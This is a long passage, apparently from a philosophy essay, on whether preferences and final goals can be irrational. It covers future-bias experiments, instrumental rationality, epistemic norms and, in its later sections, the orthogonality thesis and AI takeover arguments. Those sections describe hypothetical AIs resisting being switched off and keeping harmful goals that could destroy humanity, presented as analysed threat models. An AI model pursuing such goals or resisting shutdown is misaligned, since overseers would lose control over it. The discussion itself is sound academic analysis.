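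Participants imagined being an astronaut halfway through a ten-year voyage. The ship's dispenser normally serves bland food, but it also serves the meal the astronaut most dislikes. Either it served this meal yesterday and on nine earlier occasions, or it will serve it only once, tomorrow. The astronaut wakes up and can't remember which. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that they would prefer to learn that one of these was true. Other participants read about a favourite meal, and others read about an astronaut named Freddie instead of themselves.

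The table shows how many people had future-biased preferences, meaning they preferred ten bad meals in the past to one in the future, or one good meal in the future to ten in the past.

| | Future-biased | Opposite preference | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disliked meal, oneself | 62.5% | 18.2% | 19.3% |
| Disliked meal, Freddie | 77.1% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Favourite meal, oneself | 12.9% | 65.7% | 21.4% |
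| Favourite meal, Freddie | 16.2% | 64.9% | 18.9% |

So Parfit was right about bad experiences, at least for meals. Most people who read about a disliked meal preferred having had ten in the past to having one in the future. For favourite meals, most people also preferred to have had ten in the past. A past bad meal therefore typically counted for less than a tenth as much as a future one, while a past good meal counted for more than a tenth. So people don't ignore the past completely, contrary to what some philosophers had supposed.

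The results also undermine a popular argument that future bias is irrational. In another of Parfit's cases, an exile hears that his mother faces months of suffering before she dies, and then learns that she has already suffered and died. Parfit reports that the correction would not comfort him as it would if the suffering were his own. Several philosophers inferred that we are biased only about ourselves, which would suggest that emotion is distorting our judgment. But participants were at least as biased about Freddie as about themselves. *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias Toward the Future* reports an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which some participants compared one meal yesterday with one meal tomorrow. Those who read about their own meals were more biased than those who read about Freddie's, with average ratings of 5.8 and 4.9, but most people in both groups were biased.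 The researchers suggest that people imagine themselves in Freddie's place. They note that in a 2008 study by Caruso and colleagues, people wanted 60 percent more pay for boring work they had yet to do than for work they had already done, but gave the same figure for past and future work when asked what a randomly selected stranger should earn.

A disliked dinner is much milder than ten hours of surgery, and the researchers had to exclude 42 percent of the people they recruited. Results from other studies are mixed. *Preference for Past Pain* (2016), a University of Chicago dissertation, found that people prefer pain to be in the past, both for themselves and for others, and will accept extra past pain to avoid future pain. Greene, Latham and colleagues, in *How Much Do We Discount Past Pleasures?*, also describe the bias about pain as robust, and ask whether the bias about pleasure disappears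 when the past pleasure is greater. According to *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias*, a 2020 study of adults and children by Lee and colleagues counts against the idea that the bias is strong.

### If most people are irrational

Tom Dougherty has argued that future bias can hurt people who are also cautious about risk, even though nobody can move a pain into the past. In an example of the kind he has in mind, a coin toss has put a patient on one of two courses of treatment. The long course involves four hours of pain on Tuesday and one on Thursday, and the short course involves three hours on Thursday only. A drug will make her forget Tuesday, so she won't find out which course she is on. She would accept slightly more pain on average to make the worst possibility less bad.

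| | Long course | Short course |
|---|---|---|
| Total pain as planned | 5 h | 3 h |
| After Monday's pill | 4 h 31 min | 3 h 30 min |
| After Wednesday's pill | 5 h 1 min | 3 h 1 min |

On Monday all the pain is in the future and the long course looks worse, so she takes a pill that removes 29 minutes from Thursday's pain if she is on the long course and adds 30 if she is on the short one. On Wednesday she no longer cares about Tuesday's pain. The pain still to come is 31 minutes on the long course and three and a half hours on the short one, so the short course now looks worse. She takes a pill that removes 29 minutes from the short course and adds 30 to the long one. Whichever course she is on, she has given herself an extra minute of pain. If she had still cared about Tuesday's pain, she would have refused Wednesday's pill.

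This shows a conflict between her preferences at different times, which a moderate Humean can also criticize. It doesn't show that her relief at having the pain behind her is irrational in itself. Antti Kauppinen takes a middle position, that future bias is permissible only if a person never acts on it.

Someone who thinks the bias is irrational in itself has to say that most people have an irrational preference that they would keep after careful thought. That isn't absurd, since the students who chose one job and then priced it as if they preferred the other were also typical. But the students would probably have admitted that something had gone wrong, whereas few people in Parfit's hospital bed would feel they needed to correct their relief. If the bias is irrational anyway, a preference can be irrational even when most people share it and would keep it after reflection. Realists can accept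 this, because they don't think the facts about reasons depend on what people want.

It poses more difficulty for the argument from agony. The claim that the man has a reason to avoid pain on Tuesday rests on how obvious it seems to nearly everyone. Most people find it just as obvious that there is nothing wrong with being glad that a pain is over. A realist who rejects the second judgment may explain it by evolution, since animals that worried about the future did better than animals that dwelt on the past. But evolution would also have favoured creatures that care about future pain on every day of the week, so the same explanation casts doubt on the judgment about Tuesdays.

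If future bias is rational, the mere timing of a pain can sometimes matter, so Parfit can't object to the man simply for caring about timing. The realist needs a relevant difference between "in the past" and "on a Tuesday". It may be that the past is really over, while "Tuesday" is only a label. This is plausible if time really passes, which philosophers dispute. It also explains the astronauts' preferences poorly, because a past favourite meal is as much over as a past disliked one.

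## Whether the same argument undermines the demand to take the means to one's ends

Instrumentalists call Clara irrational for intending both to be in Paris tonight and to stay at her desk until after the only train has left. They won't call the man who wants agony irrational, because they think reason can't judge what people want for its own sake. But the claim that Clara ought to take the train or give up Paris is also evaluative. If evaluative claims are true only relative to a utility function, we can ask which function makes this one true, and what Clara has done wrong if she doesn't share it.

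Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, an essay first published in 1997, argues that instrumentalists aren't entitled to this contrast. In her view, people have to take the means to their ends only if there are also principles about which ends to adopt. She concludes that the familiar position that practical reason requires only taking the means to one's ends is incoherent.

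### A rule that nobody can break

In *The Little Prince*, a king claims to rule the stars. When the prince asks him to command a sunset, he consults an almanac and promises one for about twenty to eight that evening. Nobody ever disobeys this king, because he orders only what will happen anyway. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, uses the story to explain Korsgaard's argument, which goes roughly like this:

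1. A rule can guide people only if they can break it.
2. The instrumentalist's rule tells a person to take the means to her ends, and her ends are whatever she wants most.
3. If what she does determines what she wants most, then everything she does serves her ends, and she can't break the rule.
4. So the instrumentalist has to distinguish her ends from what she actually pursues.
5. One way is to say that her ends are the things she has reason to want. But then reason judges ends after all.
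6. The other way is to say that her ends are what she "really wants." But then the instrumentalist must add that she ought to pursue what she really wants, even when something else tempts her, and that isn't a claim about means.
7. So a rule about means always depends on some further requirement about ends.

The third step is a serious problem for economists who define preference by choice. If Clara stays at her desk, by their definition she preferred her desk to Paris. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people can then hardly fail to maximize their own utility unless they are inconsistent. Hubin thinks they can't even be inconsistent. Suppose a spa charges a dollar to enter each room, and Arnold pays for the Jacuzzi, then the sauna, then the pool, and then the Jacuzzi again. He was only enjoying the variety, but his behavior alone doesn't distinguish him from the victim of a money pump,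 who also pays at every step to end up where he started.

Instrumentalists needn't define preference by choice, however, and Hubin gives an example of someone whose conduct doesn't serve her end. Amelia wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She pursues harmony because she expects it to make her mother less overbearing, but only standing up to her mother would help. Her pursuit of harmony defeats her end, so it violates the demand to take the means to one's ends, and we can say this without judging the end to be good. Even when Amelia picks quarrels that she doesn't want, what she does differs from what she is after.

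This answers the charge that nobody can break the rule. The sixth step remains, and it puzzles Hubin at first, because instrumentalists have always said that "a person ought to pursue what she really wants," so saying it doesn't go beyond their theory. He concludes that Korsgaard's real complaint is about where reasons come from. A rule about means can transfer a reason from an end to a means, but only if there is already a reason for the end.

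### Ends as brute facts

Hubin puts the complaint as three claims that an instrumentalist seems to accept:

- practical reason endorses things only because they serve a person's ends;
- an end can't give a person reason to take the means unless there is a reason for the end;
- reason can't judge ends in themselves.

Together, these claims imply that practical reason supports nothing. Hubin rejects the claim that an end needs a reason behind it, and he defends his position with a comparison from the philosophy of law.

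A parking rule may be legally valid because a council passed it, and the council's power may come from a statute that depends on a constitution. Hans Kelsen thought the most basic law had to be valid too, or it couldn't make the others valid, and he said that lawyers presuppose its validity. H. L. A. Hart disagreed. He thought the basic rule of a legal system is the one officials use to decide which other rules are valid. It is a social fact that people accept this rule, but the rule itself is neither valid nor invalid, just as the bar in Paris that served as the standard for the meter was neither correct nor incorrect in length.

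Hubin says the same about ends. On his view, for an act to be rationally advisable just is for it to serve the person's ultimate ends, and those ends are brute facts about her psychology. This gives the charge of a category mistake some of the support it lacked in Hume's version. Hubin can explain what a terminal preference is, as Ryle could explain to the student of politics what a constitution is. A terminal preference is the standard by which we measure the rest of a person's plans.

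But the comparison supports the charge only for people who already use that standard. We can also ask whether a legal system is just, and Hart's theory doesn't make that a silly question. Hubin accepts the parallel. He says that people advise one another from many points of view, and that advice based on a person's own ends is only one kind. He would urge a committed Nazi to act against the reasons his own ends give him.

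So instrumentalists can keep their rule, but they have to give up the idea that their "ought" has an authority that other kinds lack. "Clara ought to catch the train, given that she wants most to be in Paris" becomes an ordinary factual claim, like "replacing the bridge maximizes expected $u_{500}$." In the same sense, the man who wants agony ought to seek it. A realist who says that he has every reason to avoid agony is judging him by a different standard, and Hubin's account doesn't show that this standard is the wrong one to use.

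### Whether anyone can fail to take the means

Hume never said that a person who neglects the means to their ends goes against reason. Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, thinks that Humeans should follow Hume and give up the demand to take those means. He argues that no version of the demand is both possible to break and so plainly reasonable that nobody could intelligibly challenge it.

He starts with "if you want something, you ought to take the means to it." People can certainly break this rule, but it isn't reasonable. A man who wants to give his wife a sapphire ring, and who could get one only by stealing it, should drop the plan. So the rule must let people give up the end. Even then, it can't apply to everything they want. Someone who values world peace but thinks that only the slaughter of half the world's population would bring it about needn't arrange the slaughter, and needn't stop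 valuing peace either. After several more repairs, Finlay arrives at a rule about intentions:

> If you intend an end and believe that some act is necessary for it, you ought to intend that act or stop intending the end.

The demand to take the means to one's ends is reasonable, but Finlay argues that nobody can violate it, because intending an end is intending to act to bring it about, and that means intending whatever this requires.

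Finlay tries to close a gap in this argument. Perhaps people can intend "whatever it takes" without intending the particular act that they know it takes. For comparison, a woman who turns on the light to avoid stepping on the kitten knows that this will also startle the fish, but she doesn't intend to startle them. Finlay replies that a belief about means is special because it picks out the feature of the act that brings about the end. As long as she thinks she can see the kitten only by turning on the light, her efforts to see the kitten will be efforts to turn on the light.

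Defenders of the rule point to smokers who resolve to quit and then light up. Finlay can't imagine someone smoking a cigarette while still intending never to smoke again from that moment. He thinks the smoker has changed his plan ("this will be the last"), has given up in disgust, or is telling himself that it is still yesterday in another time zone. The smoker may still *wish* that he had quit, but that is different from intending to. Korsgaard's own example is a woman who resolves to conquer her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror when her turn comes. In Finlay's view, she no longer intends to ride.

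This is convincing when the moment for action has arrived, but less so for plans made in advance. Clara may have told her sister to expect her for dinner and told her employer that she would stay until two, without ever thinking of the two promises together. Finlay suggests that when a person overlooks an intention, either her memory has failed or she doesn't really have the intention at that moment. The second suggestion seems strained, because at any given time we aren't thinking about most of what we intend to do.

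Finlay also explains why people talk as if there were such a rule. He thinks "ought" always presupposes some end. A viewer of a crime documentary who says "the murderer should have used a gun" is taking the murderer's point of view, not reporting a command that binds everyone. Such an "ought" matters to a person only as far as she cares about the end. Humeans can therefore tell Clara what she must do to get to Paris without claiming that she is rationally required to do it. If they accept this account, they answer Korsgaard completely, but they can no longer say that Clara breaks a rule of reason while the man who wants agony doesn't.

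### Weak will, dithering and toy blocks

Other philosophers still hold that Clara is irrational but deny that means are special. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) argues that philosophers have conflated two unrelated things.

For Raz, a person's reason to take a useful step comes from the worth of what the step makes possible. Annabel, who cares only about her career, has a reason to buy food for her two-year-old child, even though feeding the child isn't one of her ends. A man who plans to poison someone doesn't acquire a reason to buy poison by adopting the plan. An instrumentalist won't accept Raz's view, since it assumes that some things are worth doing regardless of what anyone wants.

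On Broome's account, which may seem simpler, reason requires the poisoner either to buy the poison or to give up his plan. Raz objects that buying the poison would be one way to comply, so the man would have a reason to buy it. To make this argument, Raz has to deny that a reason to do one thing is also a reason to do "that or something else." Otherwise any reason would produce a reason to do anything.

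The other thing is the failing we notice in people like Clara, Raz's example of a woman who has resolved to buy a car and knows that she must make an offer, but says that she has no intention of ever making one. Something has gone wrong, whether or not she should buy the car. Raz thinks it is a general failure to function as an agent, which can affect ends as easily as means. A teacher who cares about teaching well but is too lazy to comment on essays shows weakness of will. So does a teacher who knows that he ought to care about teaching well but can't bring himself to. Chronic dithering can make people miss a train, or keep them from ever settling on anything worth doing.

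If Raz is right, instrumentalists can't treat the criticism of means as the uncontroversial part of practical reason. But a Humean can accept much of Raz's account of weak will and dithering, because these are faults by the person's own standards. The man who wants agony may have neither fault, since he may pursue it promptly and with great determination.

Sylvan's doubts in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* go further. When we build a toy house out of blocks for fun, laying a block is part of building the house, not a means to it. Buying the blocks is only a precondition. Sylvan thinks most of what philosophers call taking the means is either a part or a precondition of a larger activity that the person values, and is better understood as done for the sake of that activity. Regarding one's own acts purely as means is alienating. A person who thought of her hand movements as tools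 would feel like a puppeteer. Sylvan also gives a real case, factory work done only for the wages.

That may be a good description of how people relate to projects they love. Sylvan's claim that the factory worker falls short of full rationality is less clearly right. She finds the work pointless but does it to pay her rent, which seems perfectly sensible, and any fault may lie with the factory. Replacing means with parts also doesn't answer Korsgaard's question. Someone who sets out to build a house and leaves off the roof for no reason is open to the same criticism as Clara, and we can still ask why a person should complete what she merely happens to value.

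### What the evidence supports

Critics of Hume extend the challenge to belief. They ask why "you should believe what the evidence supports" would be true apart from a utility function if "you should want this" is not.

If Ines believes that it will rain, her belief is true if it rains, regardless of anyone's utility function. That she *ought* to have true beliefs is a further claim. A commenter on a post discussed below proposed testing whether a person accepts this claim unconditionally by asking them whether a man who wants only to hold false beliefs should still believe what is true. Pointing out that his beliefs are false doesn't settle the question, because he wants them to be false.

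Terence Cuneo built an argument for moral realism on this parallel in *The Normative Web* (2007). In outline:

1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts, meaning facts about what people have reason to believe.
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.

Cuneo supports the first premise by pointing out that the two kinds of fact look suspicious for the same reasons. For example, both are supposed to apply to people regardless of what they want. The second premise is hard to deny, because anyone who argues against it seems to be offering reasons to believe something. The argument works just as well for facts about what is worth wanting.

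Christopher Cowie replies that the parallel fails. We can take "the evidence supports rain" to mean only that the evidence makes rain likely. A forecaster can agree that dark clouds make rain likely without adding that people must believe it will rain even if they don't care about the weather. On this reading, epistemic facts exist but aren't the kind that looked suspicious, so a person can accept them and still reject facts about what is worth wanting.

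Cowie's reply seems right about claims of the form "this evidence makes that likely," but how likely the evidence makes something depends on the prior, as the "grue" emeralds illustrate. If no prior is correct, then "the evidence supports green" is true only relative to a probability function, much as "replacing the bridge is better" is true relative to a probability function and a utility function. If one prior is correct, then at least one standard applies to people whether or not they accept it, which restores Cuneo's parallel.

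Raz doubts even the demand that our beliefs be consistent. When we discover a contradiction among our beliefs, we learn that at least one of them is false, but Raz's response is "Big deal!", since we already knew that some of our beliefs were false. The discovery needn't tell us which one to give up, and giving up all of them might mean losing many true ones. He thinks this is why philosophers don't abandon every principle that leads to a logical paradox.

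### Should one be a Bayesian?

Many members of the rationality community on LessWrong deny that there are facts about what one should do but hold firm opinions about how to think, which makes the community a good place to look for this problem. In *Realism and Rationality*, Garfinkel finds this combination puzzling. Members treat updating by Bayes' theorem as correct and other ways of updating as mistakes, and they hold that people should do whatever best satisfies their preferences. They also debate which decision theory is right, which reminds Garfinkel of an atheist eagerly following a dispute about which god is the true one.

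Garfinkel also objects to the common argument that people should just do what they want because there are no facts about what they should do. This conclusion no more follows than that they should "just open up souvenir shops." The objection matters for anyone who defends terminal preferences in Hume's way, because if nothing is worth wanting in itself, it doesn't follow that satisfying one's preferences is worth doing. One commenter replied that the advice was meant only to remind people that they may follow their own motives without waiting for permission, not to introduce a new "should."

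The community is less uniform than Garfinkel supposed. In a 2016 survey that a commenter cited, fewer than 15 percent of respondents chose either of the two positions on which no moral statement is true. Almost 18 percent thought that moral truths are independent of anyone's mind, and the rest preferred views on which moral truths depend on people's attitudes or deliberation. Another commenter reported meeting many people who are realists about rationality but not about morality, which is the position that Cuneo's argument challenges most.

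The replies to Garfinkel take three main forms. The most popular is that the claims are conditional. "You should be a Bayesian" means that *if* you want to understand the world, Bayesian methods will serve you better than others, at least with unlimited computing power. This is a claim about what works, and it doesn't require anyone to want to understand the world.

Garfinkel answers with the example of Alice, who says that nothing supplies protein as well as meat does, and that anyone who wants protein should therefore eat it. Bob, who cares about animals, says that people shouldn't eat meat however much they want protein. Bob accepts the fact about protein and still disagrees with Alice, so her "should" apparently added something to that fact. Garfinkel's opponent in the comments replied that it added an assumption that the listener's other goals are ordinary. Jumping off a cliff without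 a parachute is a quick way to feel excited, but it would be false to say that people who want excitement should jump, because nearly everyone also wants to live. And someone who says "if you want to murder someone without getting caught, you should plan carefully" isn't recommending murder.

This seems to be the better side of the exchange, and it fits Finlay's account of "ought." But Garfinkel has a harder case, adapted from an objection of Parfit's. The devil offers a dying man a year of certain torture in return for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion years of equally intense pleasure, plus a lollipop. The man cares only about pleasure and pain. If a year of torture counts as −1 and the lollipop as some small amount $\ell$, the offer is worth

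$$-1 + 10^{-12}\,(10^{12} + \ell) = 10^{-12}\,\ell$$

which is just above zero. One decision theorist says that he should accept. Another, who thinks people should avoid large risks, says that he shouldn't. They agree about the torture, the pleasure and the odds. If "should" simply meant "has the higher expected value," the first would be uttering a tautology and the second a contradiction, and it doesn't sound as if that is what they are doing.

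Someone who thinks evaluative claims are relative can say that the two theorists are in the same position as Ana and Ben. The calculation assumes that a trillion years of pleasure count a trillion times as much as one. But as Garfinkel notes in the comments, an agent can maximize the expected *square root* of how desirable things are and still satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Accepting the offer is therefore right relative to one utility function and wrong relative to another, and the man's own attitude to risk determines which function is his. This explains the dispute but vindicates neither theorist, since each wanted to say more than that the man should consult his own attitude to risk.

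Another reply is that the claims are shorthand addressed to people with the same preferences. One commenter compared them to a physicist's remark that two events happened at the same time. The physicist can leave out the frame of reference because listeners supply it themselves. Almost everyone wants accurate beliefs about things that affect them, so we rarely notice that "you should believe what the evidence supports" depends on that desire. The same explanation could apply to "you should avoid agony," because hardly anyone is indifferent to agony.

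This reply has to stop somewhere, and anti-realists generally say where it stops. Aliens who didn't expect the future to resemble the past would make terrible predictions by our standards. Anti-realists doubt that anyone can explain what the aliens are doing wrong without assuming those standards. Realists agree that the explanation will be circular but think the aliens are wrong anyway.

The remaining reply is that the claims express attitudes, so "you should maximize expected utility" is something like a cheer for doing so. Garfinkel doubts that people in the community mean this, since they seem to regard other methods as incorrect and not merely unappealing. Gibbard's and Silk's versions of expressivism can explain more of this, because on them a speaker can reject a rival plan and reason about it. But on these versions, the man who wants only false beliefs is still someone whose preferences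 we oppose, and he may have overlooked nothing.

Garfinkel's last worry is that anti-realism undermines itself. If there are no facts about what people should believe, then it can't be a fact that they should believe anti-realism. Parfit made this point but conceded that it may not refute the position, since a theory can be true even if nobody has a reason to believe it. An anti-realist can also say that her belief meets the standards she actually uses, such as following arguments from premises she accepts. She never claimed those standards had further backing. A realist will find this answer unsatisfying, but it is consistent, and Hubin gives the same answer about ends.

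It does require her to treat the love of truth as one more terminal preference. Unlike the man who wants agony, the man who wants false beliefs has beliefs that fail to match the world. But if he doesn't care whether they match, she can't say that his preference is a mistake. Anyone who calls him irrational, but not the man who wants agony, has to explain why people have a reason to seek truth even if they don't care about it, but no reason to avoid pain unless they care about avoiding it.

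## Whether an intelligent agent could have any goal at all

A man who wants only false beliefs would be bad at getting almost anything else. Clippy, Yudkowsky's imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips, has no such handicap, because accurate beliefs about steel and factories help it make more of them. If Clippy could be far more intelligent than any human and still want nothing but paperclips, it is tempting to conclude that there is nothing irrational about wanting only paperclips. But that doesn't follow. One question is which minds are possible, and the other is which goals are open to rational criticism. People can consistently combine either answer to one with either answer to the other:

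| | No final goal is irrational | Some final goals are irrational |
|---|---|---|
| **A highly capable agent could have almost any final goal** | Clippy is possible, and its goal isn't a mistake | Clippy is possible, and its goal is crazy |
| **Great ability rules out many final goals** | Understanding the world happens to change what minds want | Clippy would see that paperclips aren't worth pursuing, and stop |

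Adelstein defends the position at the bottom right in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, and two commenters on his post described positions in other cells. One agrees with Parfit that the man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays has a crazy preference, but thinks he could still be perfectly intelligent. The other pointed out that even someone who denies that there are moral truths can expect knowledge to change people's values. If people become better at imagining life as a slave, they will be less likely to support slavery. That could be true because of how human minds work, even if supporters of slavery haven't reasoned badly.

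### Bostrom's thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the claim about possible minds its usual name, the orthogonality thesis. According to the thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a brilliant agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

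By "intelligence" Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general." He mainly argues that an agent can use this skill to pursue any goal. Yudkowsky's simple decision-maker, which chose whether to give the sister penicillin, illustrates this. If we swap its utilities, so that her death counts as 1 and her survival as 0, giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.1 and withholding it has one of 0.7. The decision-maker now lets her die, using the same probabilities and the same formula. Bostrom adds that we misjudge the range of possible minds because the ones we know best are all human. Even an alien would probably care about food, injury or its offspring, because it would have evolved, but an artificial mind needn't care about any of them.

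If Hume was right that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, an intelligent agent could acquire all the true moral beliefs there are without changing its goals. But Bostrom says that his thesis doesn't depend on Hume, and gives three ways in which it could be true even if some beliefs do motivate:

- the agent might have other desires strong enough to outweigh whatever its moral beliefs moved it to do;
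- great intelligence might not guarantee that an agent acquires the beliefs that motivate;
- engineers might build a powerful planning system so unlike us that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires.

Bostrom writes "intelligence" rather than "rationality" because some philosophers take "rationality" to involve more. He takes no position on whether Parfit's man is irrational, since the man could be an excellent planner either way. So anyone who cites the orthogonality thesis to show that no terminal preference is irrational is using it to settle a question Bostrom left open.

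If intelligence is only skill in choosing means, it is no surprise that intelligence doesn't determine an agent's ends. The more controversial part of the thesis is that an agent could have this skill to a superhuman degree and still lack whatever might correct its ends. A later paper, whose abstract appears on LessWrong as *Arguing orthogonality published form*, supports this partly with AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that maximizes whatever reward function we give it. AIXI is impractical, but the paper also argues that physically possible superintelligent agents could have almost any goal, and that if humans can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals.

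None of this shows which goals real systems are likely to have. Bostrom notes that it might be very hard to give a superintelligent agent a goal of our choosing. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the modest claim about possibility but then rely on a stronger one, and so overestimate the chance of hostile AI.

### A heap of 91 pebbles

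*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), Yudkowsky's parable on the same subject, describes a species that cares only about sorting pebbles into correct heaps. They all accept heaps of 23 and 29 but can't explain what makes a heap correct. The reader can work out that the number has to be prime. A great leader once made a heap of 91, and his followers copied it for centuries before educated members of the species rejected it (91 = 7 × 13). Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19 (103 × 19 = 1,957).

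So the pebble sorters can be wrong about heaps, and they can use arithmetic to correct their mistakes. If "correct" means prime, a heap of 8 is incorrect no matter who builds it. The Heap Relativists, a school of cynics in the story, miss this when they warn that an AI might favor heaps of 8 and would be no more right or wrong than anyone else.

Most of the sorters make a different mistake by assuming that any sufficiently intelligent AI would see which heaps are correct and build only those. Even if the great leader had designed an AI to make as many heaps of 91 as possible, they think it would have noticed the error and rewritten its utility function. The AI would have known that 91 isn't prime, but it would have had no goal that made this matter. One reader objected that an AI designed to make *correct* heaps would work out that the sorters meant primes and would never build a heap of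 8. That is true, but only because its designers would have given it the sorters' goal.

It is harder to say how the sorters could be wrong to care about prime heaps in the first place. They could know all of arithmetic and still care. They want the heaps for their own sake, so the heaps can't fail to serve some further purpose. Their preferences can also be consistent. The remaining criticism is the realist's, that some things are worth wanting for their own sake and prime heaps aren't among them. The sorters could reply that human happiness isn't worth wanting because it isn't a heap.

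A realist needn't treat the two replies as equally good. The sorters' philosophers hold that the only justified reason to eat is to be able to sort pebbles. By their account, a starving sorter who will never sort again has no reason to eat, however much her hunger hurts. A realist will say that she obviously has one. The story is funny because readers already think that prime heaps don't matter, and a realist can count that judgment as evidence. The parable helps readers imagine a clever agent that doesn't share our goals, but it assumes that such an agent is possible and doesn't prove it.

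### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Bostrom's thesis is a premise in a well-known argument that AI could wipe out humanity. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set the argument out as follows:

1. AI may well become superintelligent, and humans couldn't then control it.
2. An agent with any level of intelligence can have any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI could destroy humanity.

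They object that "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises. The first premise is plausible if the word means a greater degree of the general intelligence that humans have. The second is plausible if it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.

If we use the general meaning throughout, the second premise is doubtful, because humans can reflect on their goals and revise them. An adult playing chess with a child may decide that an enjoyable game matters more than winning. Using the instrumental meaning throughout makes the first premise doubtful instead. Chess programs play far better than any human, but they are harmless because they evaluate only moves on the board. To be dangerous, a program would have to look beyond the board and realize, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI that can realize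 this couldn't also realize that some goals are better than others.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) answers that a superintelligent AI could consider any thought that we can, but wouldn't accept the false ones. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Müller and Cannon's list includes the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström says this is false for an agent that wants only to win at Go. If it wins the same number of games either way, the killing has a utility of zero. We could instead give "negative utility" a fixed meaning, such as reducing the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. The Go player could then agree that killing all humans has negative utility and do so anyway, because it doesn't care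 about pleasure or suffering.

Häggström accepts that such an agent could reflect on its final goal, but it would need some standard for comparing goals. A paperclip maximizer that wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead will ask which goal would lead to more paperclips, and will usually keep the one it has. Likewise, Ana's and Ben's utility functions each gave the council a reason to choose that same function. The paperclip maximizer would change its goal, but only for the sake of paperclips, if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy it and its paperclips if it refused and promised $10^{17}$ paperclips if it agreed.

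This is a good answer if a capable agent can judge everything by a single fixed goal. Müller and Cannon doubt that a generally intelligent agent would, and Häggström admits that his reasoning here is somewhat circular. He suggests that humans revise their goals because they are confused about their final goals, not because they are more intelligent than a paperclip maximizer would be. A realist could reply that some of these confused people are finding out what matters. But humans' ability to reflect on their goals doesn't show that every intelligent agent that did so would give up its harmful ones.

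### Discovering moral truths and being moved by them

Adelstein argues that a superintelligent agent would probably give up a goal like making paperclips. To take over the world, an AI would have to know calculus, and it would surely know that there can't be married bachelors. These truths aren't facts about the natural world, and he thinks that an AI that can discover them can discover moral truths in the same way. It would then pursue what is worth pursuing. He gives moral realism a probability of about 85 percent and considers the orthogonality thesis about as likely to be true as false.

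Even if there are moral truths, the argument still requires that reasoning lead an agent to believe them and that believing them motivate it. The reader who sided with Parfit rejects the first step. He compares the possible systems of belief to a spider's web with many centers, each perfectly coherent. Reasoning takes us toward a nearby center, but nothing marks the true one, so an agent that starts in the wrong place may never reach it. False views about what is possible may turn out to contradict themselves, but false moral views apparently need not.

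Adelstein replies that reasoning can also let us grasp entirely new truths. He says that evolution shaped us to have children, yet we worked out that it is irrational not to care about future Tuesdays. But humans start with similar feelings about pain, so our agreement about Tuesdays gives us little evidence about minds that start with different feelings. The two excellent philosophers in Smith's example ended up with different moral theories even though they had similar feelings.

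He also compares Clippy to a brilliant reasoner who rejects the theory of evolution. We can imagine such a reasoner, but we should expect a superintelligent AI to get evolution right. An AI that was wrong about evolution would make bad predictions about bacteria, and training that rewarded good predictions would tend to correct it. The comparison overlooks that an AI could be wrong about the value of paperclips without making any fewer paperclips.

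If the AI does come to believe that paperclips are worthless, a Humean will say that this belief can't change what it does unless it already wants to pursue what is worthwhile. Someone who rejects Hume's theory can still agree with Bostrom that the belief might motivate the AI less than its desire for paperclips does. Adelstein answers that engineers train AI systems rather than programming desires into them directly, and that an agent that had experienced pleasure would see that pleasure is more worth producing than paperclips. The fact that AI systems are trained is a reason to be unsure what they will want, but not to expect them to want what is good.

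Adelstein's other evidence is that a fully rational person would care about future Tuesdays. At most, this shows that an agent unmoved by what it knows to be worthwhile is irrational, not that it would be bad at prediction or planning. He acknowledges that most humans suffer from weakness of will and says that fully rational AIs would not, but an AI might be extremely capable without being fully rational. Another reader called the argument circular because it assumes that a sufficiently intelligent agent must be rational in Parfit's sense.

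*The domain of orthogonality* argues, against Bostrom, that if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, many combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible. Bostrom answers that an agent could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp those truths fully. If so, the truths would rule out few combinations, unless agents that plan well must also have that faculty.

Häggström points out that intelligence will make an AI good only if moral truths exist, intelligent agents can learn them, and agents who learn them act on them. Adelstein gives the first condition a probability of 85 percent. If each of the others has a probability of 70 percent given the earlier ones, the probability of all three is 0.85 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 42 percent.

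### What language models choose

Researchers have also tried to measure the preferences of existing AI systems. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, and fitted a utility function with some random variation to each model's choices. In the largest models, preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle less than 1 percent of the time. But Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the broad findings didn't replicate when a model could also answer that it was indifferent. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, made options more attractive in seven steps and compared each version with a fixed alternative. On average, the models chose each version at least as often as the less attractive one before it in only 59.5 percent of these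 series, and larger models weren't reliably more consistent. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied seven other models and found inconsistencies that a single ranking with random noise could almost never explain. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better. Even a utility function that predicts choices well may not predict other behavior. Those fitted by Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, predicted 94.4 percent of new choices, but promising a model an outcome it ranked highly didn't improve its writing. Judges preferred that work to work done for a low-ranked outcome 51.2 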